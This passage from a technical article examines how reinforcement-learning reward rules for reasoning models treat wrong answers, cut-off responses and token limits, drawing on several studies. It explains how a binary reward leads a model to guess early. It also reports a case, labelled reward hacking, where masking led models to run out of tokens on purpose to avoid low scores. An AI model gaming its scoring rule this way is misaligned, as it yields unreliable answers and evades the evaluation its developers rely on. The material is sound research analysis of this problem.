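where α sets the strength of the effect. Wrong answers and cut-off responses still get 0. Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct, one a guess after 1,000 tokens and the other a full argument of 3,000 tokens. Their average length is 2,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 1,000, so z is −1 for the guess and +1 for the argument. With α at 0.05, the guess earns 1.05 and the argument 0.95. Their advantages are about +1.84 and +1.61, whereas the binary reward would have given each of them +1.73.

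So the length reward scores a lucky early guess slightly higher than a sound long solution, which makes it a poor stand-in for the plain binary reward. But the difference is smallest on the hardest questions. When only one response in a group is correct, there is nothing to compare it with, so z is 0 and the reward is exactly 1. If the model gets a question right 4% of the time, about six in seven groups with any correct response have only one. The length reward is therefore nearly always the same as the binary one on such questions. The model could still learn to write shorter responses on easier questions and carry that habit over to the hard ones.

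The extra weight for hard questions could also encourage guessing. If a model gets a hard question right only by luck, giving those successes more weight strengthens whatever behaviour produced them.

The penalty counteracts this by scoring a wrong answer −1, while a cut-off response still scores 0. Zhang and Zuo report that the method with all three changes improved both accuracy and conciseness, and that their 14-billion-parameter model was the best of its size at the time.

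### Many more answers, few of them right

The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test than the 2024 one because Zhang and Zuo's validation set, used to monitor training, included problems from 2024. They grouped the 2025 problems by difficulty and sampled 32 responses to each one. On the hardest problems, the starting model gave an answer in only 2.0 of the 32 samples on average, and 0.9 of those answers were correct. It ran out of tokens in nearly all the other samples.

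After training with the length reward and no penalty, the model gave 13.9 answers on average, 1.3 of them correct. The version trained with the penalty gave 7.7 answers on average, 1.5 of them correct. The other measures follow from these averages.

| Hardest 2025 AIME problems | Starting model | Length reward, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per 32 samples | 2.0 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
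| Correct answers | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers | 1.1 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| Coverage | 6% | 43% | 24% |
| Pass@1 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Precision (correct / answers) | 45% | 9% | 19% |
| Net score | −0.6 | −35 | −15 |

Training without the penalty made the model answer about seven times as often. Its pass@1 rose by 1.3 points, which looks like an improvement if accuracy is the only measure. But the share of its answers that were correct fell from nearly half before training to about one in eleven after.

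The additional answers were worse still. The trained model gave 11.9 more answers than the starting model and got 0.4 more right, so the extra ones were correct about 3% of the time:

(1.3 − 0.9) / (13.9 − 2.0) = 0.4 / 11.9 ≈ 3.4%

Because the published averages are rounded, the true figure could be from about 2.5% to 4.2%. It is also a net figure, since training may have changed some of the original answers as well as adding new ones, and the averages can't separate the two effects. Still, 3% is far above the 0.1% expected from blind guessing on the AIME, so the new answers were not random numbers. They could be educated guesses or the results of complete but mistaken arguments.

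The model trained with the penalty gave 5.7 more answers than the starting model and got 0.6 more right, so about 11% of the additional answers were correct. It produced half as many wrong answers as the model trained without the penalty and slightly more correct ones, which is the paper's best evidence for the penalty. But the penalty did not restore the starting model's precision. The starting model had the best net score on these problems only because it rarely answered.

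The penalty's advantage was not consistent across the test, and results were mixed on problems of medium difficulty. A clear improvement on those problems would have been stronger evidence for the penalty, because a model could solve many of them by continuing and so loses more by answering too early.

### How precision depends on the averaging

Zhang and Zuo's table also has a precision column, but its values differ from the ratios above, which divide correct answers by all answers. This may be because there are two ways to average precision over several problems. Suppose a model gives one answer to the first problem, which is correct, and 19 answers to the second, one of which is correct. If we pool all the answers, 2 out of 20 are correct, so precision is 10%. If we calculate precision for each problem first, we get 100% and about 5%, which average to about 53%.

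Precision is also undefined for a problem without any answers, because it would be zero divided by zero. Adding such a problem to the example leaves the pooled precision at 10%. The average over problems stays at 53% if we ignore the new problem but falls to 35% if we count its precision as zero. This choice matters a great deal for the starting model, which gave so few answers that it may have given none to some of the hardest problems.

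The pooled ratio better indicates how much to trust an answer because it weights every answer equally. The average over problems weights every problem equally, so a single lucky answer on one problem can count as much as 30 wrong answers on another. It is therefore unwise to compare precision figures from different papers without checking how each was calculated.

### What the runs cannot separate

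The increase in answering is much better established than the increase in accuracy. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so the group of hardest ones is small. If that group had ten problems, the averages would correspond to 20 answers before training, 9 of them correct, and 139 after training without the penalty, 13 of them correct. Four more correct answers in 320 attempts could easily be chance, and so could the small lead in correct answers of the model trained with the penalty. An increase of 119 answers could not be chance, and with only 32 samples per problem, it must have come from at least four problems.

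The original claim about solve-all is harder to assess, because Zhang and Zuo never published the figures, and the results by difficulty can't replace them. On the hardest problems, even the starting model was right in fewer than one in 30 samples, so its solve-all rate was practically zero and could hardly fall. Any drop would have to come from the easier problems, where average accuracy doesn't reveal it. If ten questions have an average accuracy of 90%, the solve-all rate over eight samples is 43% when every question is at 90%, but 90% when nine are at 100% and one is at 0%.

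Zhang and Zuo also have no results by difficulty for plain GRPO, because they had lost that model's checkpoint, the saved copy of its parameters, and could not run the later test. The published comparison by difficulty is between a model with no further training and one trained with a length reward. A length reward encourages shorter responses, and a model that writes less will reach the limit less often whether or not it guesses. Much of the increase from 2.0 answers to 13.9 could come from the length reward and not from the equal treatment of wrong and cut-off responses.

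The penalty has a similar problem because no run adds it alone to a binary reward. Its effect could therefore depend on the length reward and on the extra weight for hard questions. It may have helped mainly by undoing guessing that those two changes had encouraged. Zhang and Zuo note that they did not search for the best settings, so a penalty of 1 may not be the right size. Chen and Li later tested penalties for wrong answers under a hard token limit.

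### Harder problems can also lower precision

Precision can fall even when a model does no worse on the problems it already answered, because the newly answered problems may be harder. Suppose a model finishes 50 out of 100 problems and gets 80% of them right. After training, it finishes those 50 and 30 more. It gets 41 of the original 50 right (82%) and 12 of the 30 new ones (40%). Its precision falls from 80% to 66%, even though it improved on the original problems and solved some new ones.

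Yang found signs of this when he compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts, which came from finishing more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had failed to solve in eight complete attempts. Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished accounted for 82% of the overall change in accuracy, counting both gains and losses.

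Four of the 20 models trained under a cap that often cut off the starting model. On physics problems, finishing more often raised their accuracy by 7.8 points on average, while being right more often when they finished added only 0.2 points. Reliability added 2.1 points when Yang measured it only on problems where both the starting and trained models finished at least seven of eight responses. The new, harder problems had offset most of that improvement. Reliability on physics also improved for all 16 other models, whose caps had rarely cut off the starting model.

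With a higher token limit, the starting models could often solve the problems on which the trained models had done better. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher under the 4,000-token limit. The trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when they had 64,000 tokens. Yang also did a small training run of his own, after which the model used about half as many words such as "wait" and "actually", which often mark a change of direction. It was no less reliable on problems that it had finished both before and after training. This suggests that a model can learn to fit under a cap partly by changing direction less often, without losing reasoning it needs.

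These results are good evidence that training under a cap doesn't generally make models less reliable on problems they could already finish. They are much weaker evidence about the hardest AIME problems in Zhang and Zuo's test, where the starting model finished only 2 responses in 32. Yang's comparison would exclude those problems because it includes only problems that both models finish nearly every time. Guessing is most likely on the problems it excludes.

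The model may have gotten only 3% of the additional answers right because it stopped reasoning that would have led to the right answer, or because it reached the end of reasoning that was wrong anyway. Giving the starting model enough tokens to finish the same problems would help to show which. If 40% of its finished answers were right, the model would have lost a real chance of solving these problems by answering early. If still only 3% were right, more reasoning would not have prevented the failures, and the limit would have been hiding them.

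## How cut-off responses are scored and what each choice teaches

When a response reaches the token limit without an answer, developers can score it zero, leave it out of the update, penalize it or make the model answer anyway. They can also raise the limit so that fewer responses reach it. Each choice affects how much a model gains by guessing instead of running out of tokens.

### Finishing more often and answering better

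He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, separate two ways in which training can raise accuracy under a limit. For any one question,

accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of the responses that finish

This is the earlier rule that pass@1 equals coverage times precision. The binary reward goes up by the same amount whichever factor improves.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40% of its responses reached that limit. Accuracy on the training questions rose from the start, but among the responses that finished, it fell sharply over the first 100 steps and then recovered slightly. The early gain came mainly from a steep drop in the number of cut-off responses.

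Such a drop in precision could come from the model guessing or from it finishing harder problems for the first time. The averages that He and colleagues report fit either explanation.

### One group under four scoring rules

In the earlier group of eight responses, four are cut off and four are guesses, one of which is correct. Their advantages depend on the scoring rule as follows.

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Correct guess | Each wrong guess | Each cut-off response | Total for the four guesses |
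|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +1.51 |
| Masked, but counted in the group average | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | +1.51 |
| Masked and left out of the group average | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 | +3.59 |

The zero-reward row repeats the earlier result that training favours guessing. The other rows show what happens when developers try to treat cut-off responses more carefully.

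### Leaving cut-off responses out of the update

Masking a cut-off response sets its contribution to the update to zero, so the update doesn't directly make its tokens more or less likely. *DAPO* argued for masking in March 2025 because sound reasoning can get a bad score solely for being long, which adds noise to training. Masking cut-off responses raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. The practice spread, and Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes it as a setting that every guide recommended.

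The two masked rows in the table differ only in whether the cut-off responses still count towards the group average. If they do, they pull the average down, and a lucky guess gets the same large advantage as before, so training still encourages early guessing.

If they don't count, the model competes only against its own finished responses. Let m be the average accuracy of those responses and σ the standard deviation of their rewards. In a large group, an answer with a chance q of being right then has an expected advantage of

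(q − m) / σ

while a cut-off response gets exactly 0. When finished responses are right half the time, a 10% guess has an expected advantage of (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.8. The model does better to run out of tokens than to make that guess. But the same is true of a complete, honest argument with a 40% chance of being right, which gets −0.2. A model can therefore avoid bad scores by failing to finish whenever its chances are below average.

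He and colleagues tried both versions. When they left cut-off responses out of the average, the finished responses became more accurate, as intended, but the share of cut-off responses rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. The other version's results fell between these and those from plain zero reward. With 32,000 tokens, enough for nearly every response to finish, all three models were equally accurate. Since zero reward also produced shorter responses, He and colleagues trained their released models without masking.

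In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) mask only some cut-off responses when training models to write code. A response qualifies for masking if it hasn't started repeating itself, which they check by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before, and they mask a random share of those that qualify. When they masked every cut-off response, accuracy rose quickly and then declined. When they masked only some, accuracy rose more slowly but for longer, and peaked higher. Masking 30% was enough to make responses lengthen about as fast as masking all of them.

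With a training limit of about 4,000 tokens, their smaller model solved 23.3% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, against 20.4% for a version of DAPO. With twice as many tokens allowed in the test, their model solved 24.0% and the DAPO version stayed at 20.4%. Masking may not account for the whole difference, because their method also sets the randomness of sampling differently. Because their group average includes the masked responses, a correct guess keeps its full advantage.

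Masking can also leave too little to learn from. Verma turned it on for a model whose normal reasoning was often longer than the limit. It removed most of the batch, the few responses left in each group were usually all correct or all incorrect, and learning stalled without the training loss showing why. Verma gives no figures for this run, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose finished responses are right half the time, and the average leaves out cut-off responses. A group of eight then contains both a right and a wrong answer 98% of the time if 10% of responses are cut off, but only 31% of the time if 80% are. Masking had hidden the fact that the limit was too low, and Verma's solution was to raise it.

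### A penalty that grows near the limit

*DAPO* also introduced a gradual penalty to discourage excessive length before a response reaches the limit. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose no reward. Beyond that, the deduction grows linearly to 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Adding this penalty raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. It was the third of several changes added one after another, so its effect might have been different in another order.

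The penalty makes guessing more attractive. With DAPO's basic reward of +1 or −1, a short wrong answer gets −1 and a cut-off response gets −2. The last row of the table shows the same gap with a basic reward of 1 or 0. Even the three wrong guesses get positive advantages there, because they are better than the group's average. If all four guesses were wrong, they would get +1 each and the cut-off responses −1 each, whereas the binary reward would have taught the model nothing. (The complete DAPO system avoids this second problem because it discards groups with no correct answer.)

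Under this scoring, answering now still earns q, but continuing earns f × a − (1 − f), where f is the chance of finishing in time and a is the accuracy of finished answers. In the earlier example, where a guess is right 10% of the time and finished reasoning is right 80% of the time, continuing is now worthwhile only if the chance of finishing is above 61%, up from 12.5%. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better than continuing unless the chance of finishing is above 56%. GRPO-LEAD does the opposite and penalizes a wrong answer more than a cut-off response.

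### What a tight limit costs when the model has more tokens

Accuracy at the training limit can't show whether a model has lost the ability to use more tokens. To check for this, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small models under tight limits, then gave them up to 16 times as many tokens on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They used GRPO with the binary reward, groups of eight responses and at most 300 updates. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and averaged the results.

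| Token limit in the test | Untrained model | Trained with 4,000 tokens | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 17.2% | +17.2 |
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | +34.8 |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | +36.5 |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | +8.7 |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | −17.4 |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | −30.2 |

At the training limit, the trained model scores far higher than the untrained model, but with 64,000 tokens the untrained model is ahead by 30 points. The trained model hardly used the extra room, averaging about 5,000 tokens per response compared with 27,000 for the untrained model. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the model has learned the limit and still keeps to it after developers remove it.

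The cut-off rates show how reliable the finished answers are. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the untrained model ran out of tokens in about 7% of its responses and was wrong in roughly 15%, so 84% of its finished responses were right. The trained model almost never ran out, but only about 49% of its finished responses were right. Its net score was around −3, compared with +63 for the untrained model. At 4,000 tokens, the limit used in its training, about 22% of the trained model's responses were cut off and 42% were wrong, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

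The pattern held for the other two models at both limits the researchers tested with each. It appeared in all 18 runs of the main experiment, and again when the researchers replaced the mathematics problems in training with varied computer-generated puzzles. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, training on the puzzles raised AIME accuracy by only 0.6 points at the training limit and lowered it by 10.6 points at the longer limit of 16,000 tokens.

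To check whether the trained model was just stopping too soon, the researchers deleted its answer, added the word "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times per problem. This added about 2,600 tokens to the average response but did not improve AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself and hadn't just taught the model to stop early. The test is weak, though, because even the extended responses were much shorter than the untrained model's. It doesn't rule out that the trained model could benefit from another 20,000 tokens if it had a reason to try a different approach.

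### Forcing an answer removes the reason to stop early

In another set of runs, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and varied only how they treated cut-off responses. One option was budget forcing, in which the software closed the reasoning when a response reached the limit, added the opening words of a final answer and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to complete it. The table shows the change in AIME accuracy compared with the untrained model.

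| Treatment of cut-off responses | Change at 8,000 tokens | Change at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Masking | +29.2 points | −19.1 points |
| Penalty over the last 512 tokens | +35.0 points | −28.8 points |
| Forced answer | −2.2 points | −1.6 points |

The researchers trained only one model for each row, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the first three rows at 64,000 tokens could change if the experiment were repeated. The last row is clearly different because, with forced answers, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens and gained nothing at 8,000.

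The stopping rule explains why. When software forces an answer at the limit, a response that doesn't finish still has some chance of being right. Call that chance g. Continuing then earns

f × a + (1 − f) × g

In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of finishing and a forced answer that is right 10% of the time, the expected reward for continuing to reason is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for guessing now. As long as further reasoning doesn't make the answer worse, the model never gains by stopping early, because it can still guess at the end.

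The same rule gives a model no reason to learn to finish sooner, because it isn't penalized for filling the whole limit. That is a problem in a test without forcing, where unfinished responses still count as failures. In such a test, the model trained this way scored 7.0% at 8,000 tokens, slightly less than the untrained model. When the researchers forced the untrained model to answer at that limit, it scored about 22%. They published no such test of the trained model, so it isn't clear whether training had improved its answers. A developer who plans to force answers in use as well would need the trained model's score with forcing.

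A further experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues shows that forced answers can do serious harm in fine-tuning, which, unlike reinforcement learning, trains the model to imitate example texts. The researchers prepared two sets of the model's own correct solutions, all with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In one set, the model had finished naturally. In the other, software had cut the reasoning off and forced an answer, and the researchers kept only the responses with right answers.

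Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions lowered accuracy by 1.4 points at 8,000 tokens and raised it by 4.3 at 64,000. Fine-tuning on forced ones raised accuracy by 9.3 points at 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 38.4 at 64,000, the largest loss in the study. This is probably because the model learned to imitate the sudden stop. The forced examples were in effect successful guesses, in which the model broke off halfway through an argument and stated the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the software ended the reasoning, so the model didn't need to learn to do so.

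Two other changes softened the trade-off without removing it. Training on easier problems, where 24% rather than 79% of the untrained model's responses exceeded the limit, gained 11.6 points at 8,000 tokens and lost 6.8 at 64,000. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model gained 23.2 points and lost 8.6. Dr. GRPO, which does not average the update over each response's length, gave nearly the same result as ordinary GRPO, so that averaging probably does not cause the trade-off. Runs that gained more at the training limit generally lost more with extra tokens.

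### How much of the gain is early answering

Budget forcing can also measure how much a model gains simply by answering in time. If an untrained model does much better when software makes it answer at the limit, some of the gain from training may come from answering sooner rather than from better reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues ran this test on AIME problems, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

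| Model and test | Limit | Untrained | Untrained, forced to answer | Trained at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, AIME | 4,000 | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 4,000 | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LiveCodeBench | 4,000 | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, AIME | 2,000 | 26.1% | 30.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemma4-E2B, AIME | 2,000 | 2.8% | 17.8% | 15.9% |

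The figures for the untrained models include an allowance of 16 tokens for the answer on GPQA, 120 on AIME and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench.

Forcing Qwen to answer added 8.9 points on AIME, about a quarter of the gain from training, and 56.2 points on GPQA, nearly nine tenths of the gain. On AIME, training therefore did much more than make the model answer in time. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half of the trained model's finished answers were right, compared with 9.4% of forced answers, so many of the finished answers probably came from shorter reasoning that reached a solution.

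On GPQA, forcing the model to answer produced most of the improvement without any training. The model scored 60.3% this way, while picking options at random for unfinished responses would have scored about 28%. So in many cases its partial reasoning had already pointed to the right option, and it had kept checking until it ran out of tokens.

Gemma's result gives the least support for training under a limit. On AIME, the untrained model with forced answers scored two points higher than the trained one. That difference is too small to mean much, but training clearly had no large advantage over forcing at that limit, and forcing took almost no extra compute.

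These measurements also allow a rough check of the stopping rule. When Qwen has spent 4,000 tokens on an AIME problem, an immediate answer is right about 9% of the time. If it continues, it answers correctly 5% to 9% of the time under an 8,000-token limit and 34% to 39% of the time under a 16,000-token limit, depending on the evaluation. So guessing at that point scores at least as well as continuing under the lower limit, but much worse under the higher one. These figures are averages over all the problems, and guessing may be the better choice even under the higher limit on the hardest problems, where Qwen is least likely to finish.

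Stating the limit in the prompt didn't help much. When given a budget of 4,000 tokens, the untrained model only shortened its average response from about 27,000 tokens to 23,000. A model trained with a stated budget did respond to it, but became less accurate.

### Raising the limit

A higher limit reduces the incentive to guess because the model is more likely to finish. It also makes training require more compute, so some developers begin with a low limit and raise it later. He et al. compared a run that used a 16,000-token limit throughout with one that began at 8,000 and switched to 16,000 after 540 steps. Both reached about 60% on the 2024 AIME, and the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours of training over 1,000 steps.

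They found no lasting damage from the low limit. After the first stage of training, one of their released models had similar accuracy on the AIME when allowed 32,000 tokens, but its average response had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. In the later stages, its responses grew longer again and its accuracy improved.

Li and colleagues found the opposite for code. A low limit early in training reduced the length and variety of responses, and the effects persisted after the researchers raised the limit. The damage was greater when the first limit was tighter or lasted longer, and beyond a certain point the models barely recovered.

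The two findings may be compatible. When He and colleagues began training, about 40% of responses reached the limit, so most could still finish, and training had long successful responses to reinforce. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments with an 8,000-token limit, the untrained model exceeded the limit on 79% of the training problems, and its typical response was about 19,000 tokens long. A limit that removes only the longest responses is probably much less harmful than one that removes nearly all of them. Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't continue training under a higher limit, so their models might have recovered too. A model that has learned to stop early could recover only if it produced some longer responses by chance and those succeeded more often.

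### Limits as a way to make reasoning shorter

Some researchers set a low limit on purpose to shorten responses, because reasoning models often use thousands of tokens on questions that need a few hundred. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. A limit of 8,192 tokens shortened the average response by 71%, from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.3%.

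The loss was greater on hard problems. On the AIME, accuracy fell by 4.1 points with that limit and by 9.7 points with a limit of 4,096. More than 75% of the AIME responses were originally longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, an easier benchmark. An average over easy and hard problems can therefore hide much of the loss on hard problems.

Liu and colleagues object that a hard limit scores a long correct solution the same as a wrong one. In their alternative, the model has 16,384 tokens, and a correct answer earns 1, or 1.5 if it stays within a target length such as 4,096 tokens. A wrong answer earns −0.5. When the model is nearly certain to finish a long solution, a quick guess earns as much on average only if it is at least three quarters as accurate. A long correct solution still earns 1, so the model continues to learn from successful long reasoning.

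*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a plain limit. The model generates several responses to each question and learns only from those that are both correct and short enough. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average response from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 30.7% on the 2024 AIME problems and fell from 26.0% to 23.3% on the 2025 ones, which together suggest no large change. A 7-billion-parameter model's responses became about 70% shorter, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

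This seems to contradict the 30-point loss that Zavidnyi and colleagues measured, but the experiments differ in at least two important ways. The smaller model had little accuracy to lose, since it solved only about a quarter of the AIME problems even with long responses, whereas the untrained Qwen3.5-4B solved 78%. Zhao and colleagues also used only solutions the model had finished by itself. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, training on such solutions preserved accuracy at 64,000 tokens, while training on solutions with a forced ending destroyed much of it. The filter still can't separate sound short solutions from lucky guesses, so this method can also reward guessing early.

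Shorter responses can also be a clear benefit on tasks that need less reasoning. After training on mathematics with an 8,000-token output limit, Qwen3.5-4B used about 4,600 tokens per GPQA question instead of 11,200, and its accuracy with a 64,000-token limit fell by only 2.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, it used about 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300 and lost 1 point. The same training lowered its AIME score by about 25 points.

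Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, apply a tight limit to three problems at once. They put the problems in one prompt, with 8,000 tokens to share among them, and reward the model for each correct answer. A response that solves two problems and runs out of tokens during the third still gets two thirds of the credit for accuracy. The model can therefore learn from a group in which every response is cut off, which it can't do under the usual reward. If four responses solve zero, one, two and one problems before running out, their rewards differ, and training can favour the one that solved two.

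The shared limit gives the model a reason to be brief, because tokens it uses on the first problem are not available for the others. When Yang and colleagues tested two models on single problems, average accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for one and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the other, with responses about a quarter shorter. Training also used about a fifth as many tokens per step as ordinary GRPO with a 32,000-token limit. But the reward still doesn't penalize wrong answers, and a quick guess on a hard problem now leaves more tokens for an easier one. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and length but not how often the models guessed, and they didn't train a model on single problems with the same 8,000-token limit for comparison.

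## How a penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive

A penalty can remove the incentive to guess by making a wrong answer cost more than running out of tokens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns w and no answer earns u. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q + (1 − q)w on average, which is more than u when

q > (u − w) / (1 − w)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. Under the binary reward, w and u are both 0, so the break-even accuracy is 0 and any guess with some chance of success pays. If no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, the break-even accuracy becomes

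λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and no answer scores 0. Guessing then beats giving no answer, on average, only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of λ = 1 and 20% for λ = 0.25. With λ = 1, a guess that is right 30% of the time scores 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average, so the model does better to give no answer.

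If a model followed this rule perfectly, its precision would be at least the break-even accuracy, as He, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. It would usually be higher, because most answers would be more likely to be right than the threshold requires. For example, if the chances of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model facing a penalty of 1 would answer half of the questions and get 75% of those right.

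### Choosing the size of the penalty

A developer who wants answers only above some target accuracy t can turn the formula around:

λ = t / (1 − t)

A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this formula for grading language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. (Their text pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but under their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so a model can never gain by saying "I don't know". They want the instructions for each question to state the target and the penalty, as exams with negative marking do.

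The old SAT, an American college admission test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The break-even accuracy was therefore 20%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is correct, so a student who could rule out one option gained on average by guessing. The American Mathematics Competitions don't deduct points for wrong answers, but they give 6 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a blank. Dividing by 6 gives u = 0.25 for a blank and w = 0 for a wrong answer, so the break-even accuracy is 25%. Deducting a third of a point for a wrong answer and giving nothing for a blank would produce the same break-even accuracy, so the two rules create the same incentive.

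Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call the formula Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input, and tested it in training. Their model could decline a grade-school math problem for a reward of 0. When it answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so answering and declining should have had the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. With penalties below that, the model kept answering at least 97% of new problems. With a penalty four times as large, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

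The formula predicted the direction of training for the model as a whole, but not for each problem. Accuracy can also change during training. At a penalty of 2.93, answering is worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, but the model ended up answering 94% of the problems because its accuracy rose past 75% while it was still answering.

### The stopping rule with a penalty

A model that still has tokens left can also continue reasoning. As before, let f be the chance that it finishes in time and a the accuracy of its finished answers. If b is the break-even accuracy, answering now pays more than continuing when

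q > f × a + (1 − f) × b

The binary reward has b = 0, which gives the earlier rule, q > f × a. A penalty raises the threshold for q by (1 − f) × b, so it has the most effect when the model is unlikely to finish.

In the earlier example, a guess is right 10% of the time, and the model has a 10% chance of finishing and 80% accuracy if it finishes. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a reward of 0 for no answer, guessing is worthwhile only if the guess is right more than 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 53% of the time. The average rewards are as follows.

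| Scoring | Answer now | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 0, no answer 0 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Wrong −1, no answer 0 | −0.80 | +0.06 |
| Wrong −1, no answer −1 | −0.80 | −0.84 |

The second row reverses the incentive, while the third leaves guessing ahead.

A much smaller penalty would also make continuing the better choice here, because guessing early has an expected reward only 0.02 higher under the binary reward. Any penalty above about 0.023 removes that advantage. But once the model has room left only for an answer, f is 0 and the rule becomes q > b. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then still raises the expected reward unless λ is above 0.11. With a penalty between about 0.023 and 0.11, the model would gain by reasoning for as long as possible and guessing at the last moment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

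If the model is certain to finish, f is 1 and the penalty drops out of the rule. The penalty therefore gives the model no incentive to reason longer on tasks such as the subsequence puzzle, where reasoning hardly affected the score. If the accuracy of even finished answers is below b, the model earns more by never finishing, so a penalty can reduce the number of attempts.

### Why a wrong answer must score below an unfinished one

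If wrong answers and cut-off responses both earn −1, the break-even accuracy is (−1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0. This reward is twice the binary reward, minus 1, so GRPO's advantages stay the same, as they did with DAPO's basic reward. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages double but keep the same signs.

The earlier group of eight, with one correct guess, three wrong guesses and four cut-off responses, shows the difference.

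| Scoring | Correct guess | Each wrong guess | Each cut-off response | Total for the four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +1.51 |
| Wrong −1, no answer −1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +1.51 |
| Wrong −0.25, no answer 0 | +2.52 | −0.73 | −0.08 | +0.33 |
| Wrong −1, no answer 0 | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 | −1.51 |

In this example, 25% of guesses are right. With a penalty of 0.25, guessing breaks even at 20% accuracy, so training still slightly favours it. With a penalty of 1, the break-even accuracy rises to 50%, so training favours running out of tokens instead, by exactly as much as it favoured guessing without a penalty.

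A developer can easily give wrong answers and cut-off responses the same score by accident. A response with no boxed answer fails the comparison with the reference, so code that assigns −1 to every failed comparison will penalize cut-off responses too. The developer would see negative rewards in the logs, but the model would have the same incentive to guess as it did under zero-or-one rewards.

The description of GRPO-LEAD could lead to this mistake, because Zhang and Zuo's formula gives −1 to an "incorrect" response without saying whether that includes one with no answer. However, a figure in the revised version of the paper shows a response that ran to 14,336 tokens without an answer and got 0. Zhang and Zuo also point out that the average reward for answering is about 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above 50%. This deters guessing only if the model could get 0 by not answering.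 The number of answers fell after they added the penalty, which suggests that their code did give 0 to responses without an answer.

### Scoring rules in published work

Some published rules score an unfinished response lower than a wrong answer. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) give +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response without a boxed answer. They borrowed the rule from earlier training code to speed up learning, and it teaches a model to box its answer so the checker can find it. But they limited their Qwen models to 3,072 tokens, so a response cut off before it reaches a boxed answer also gets −1.

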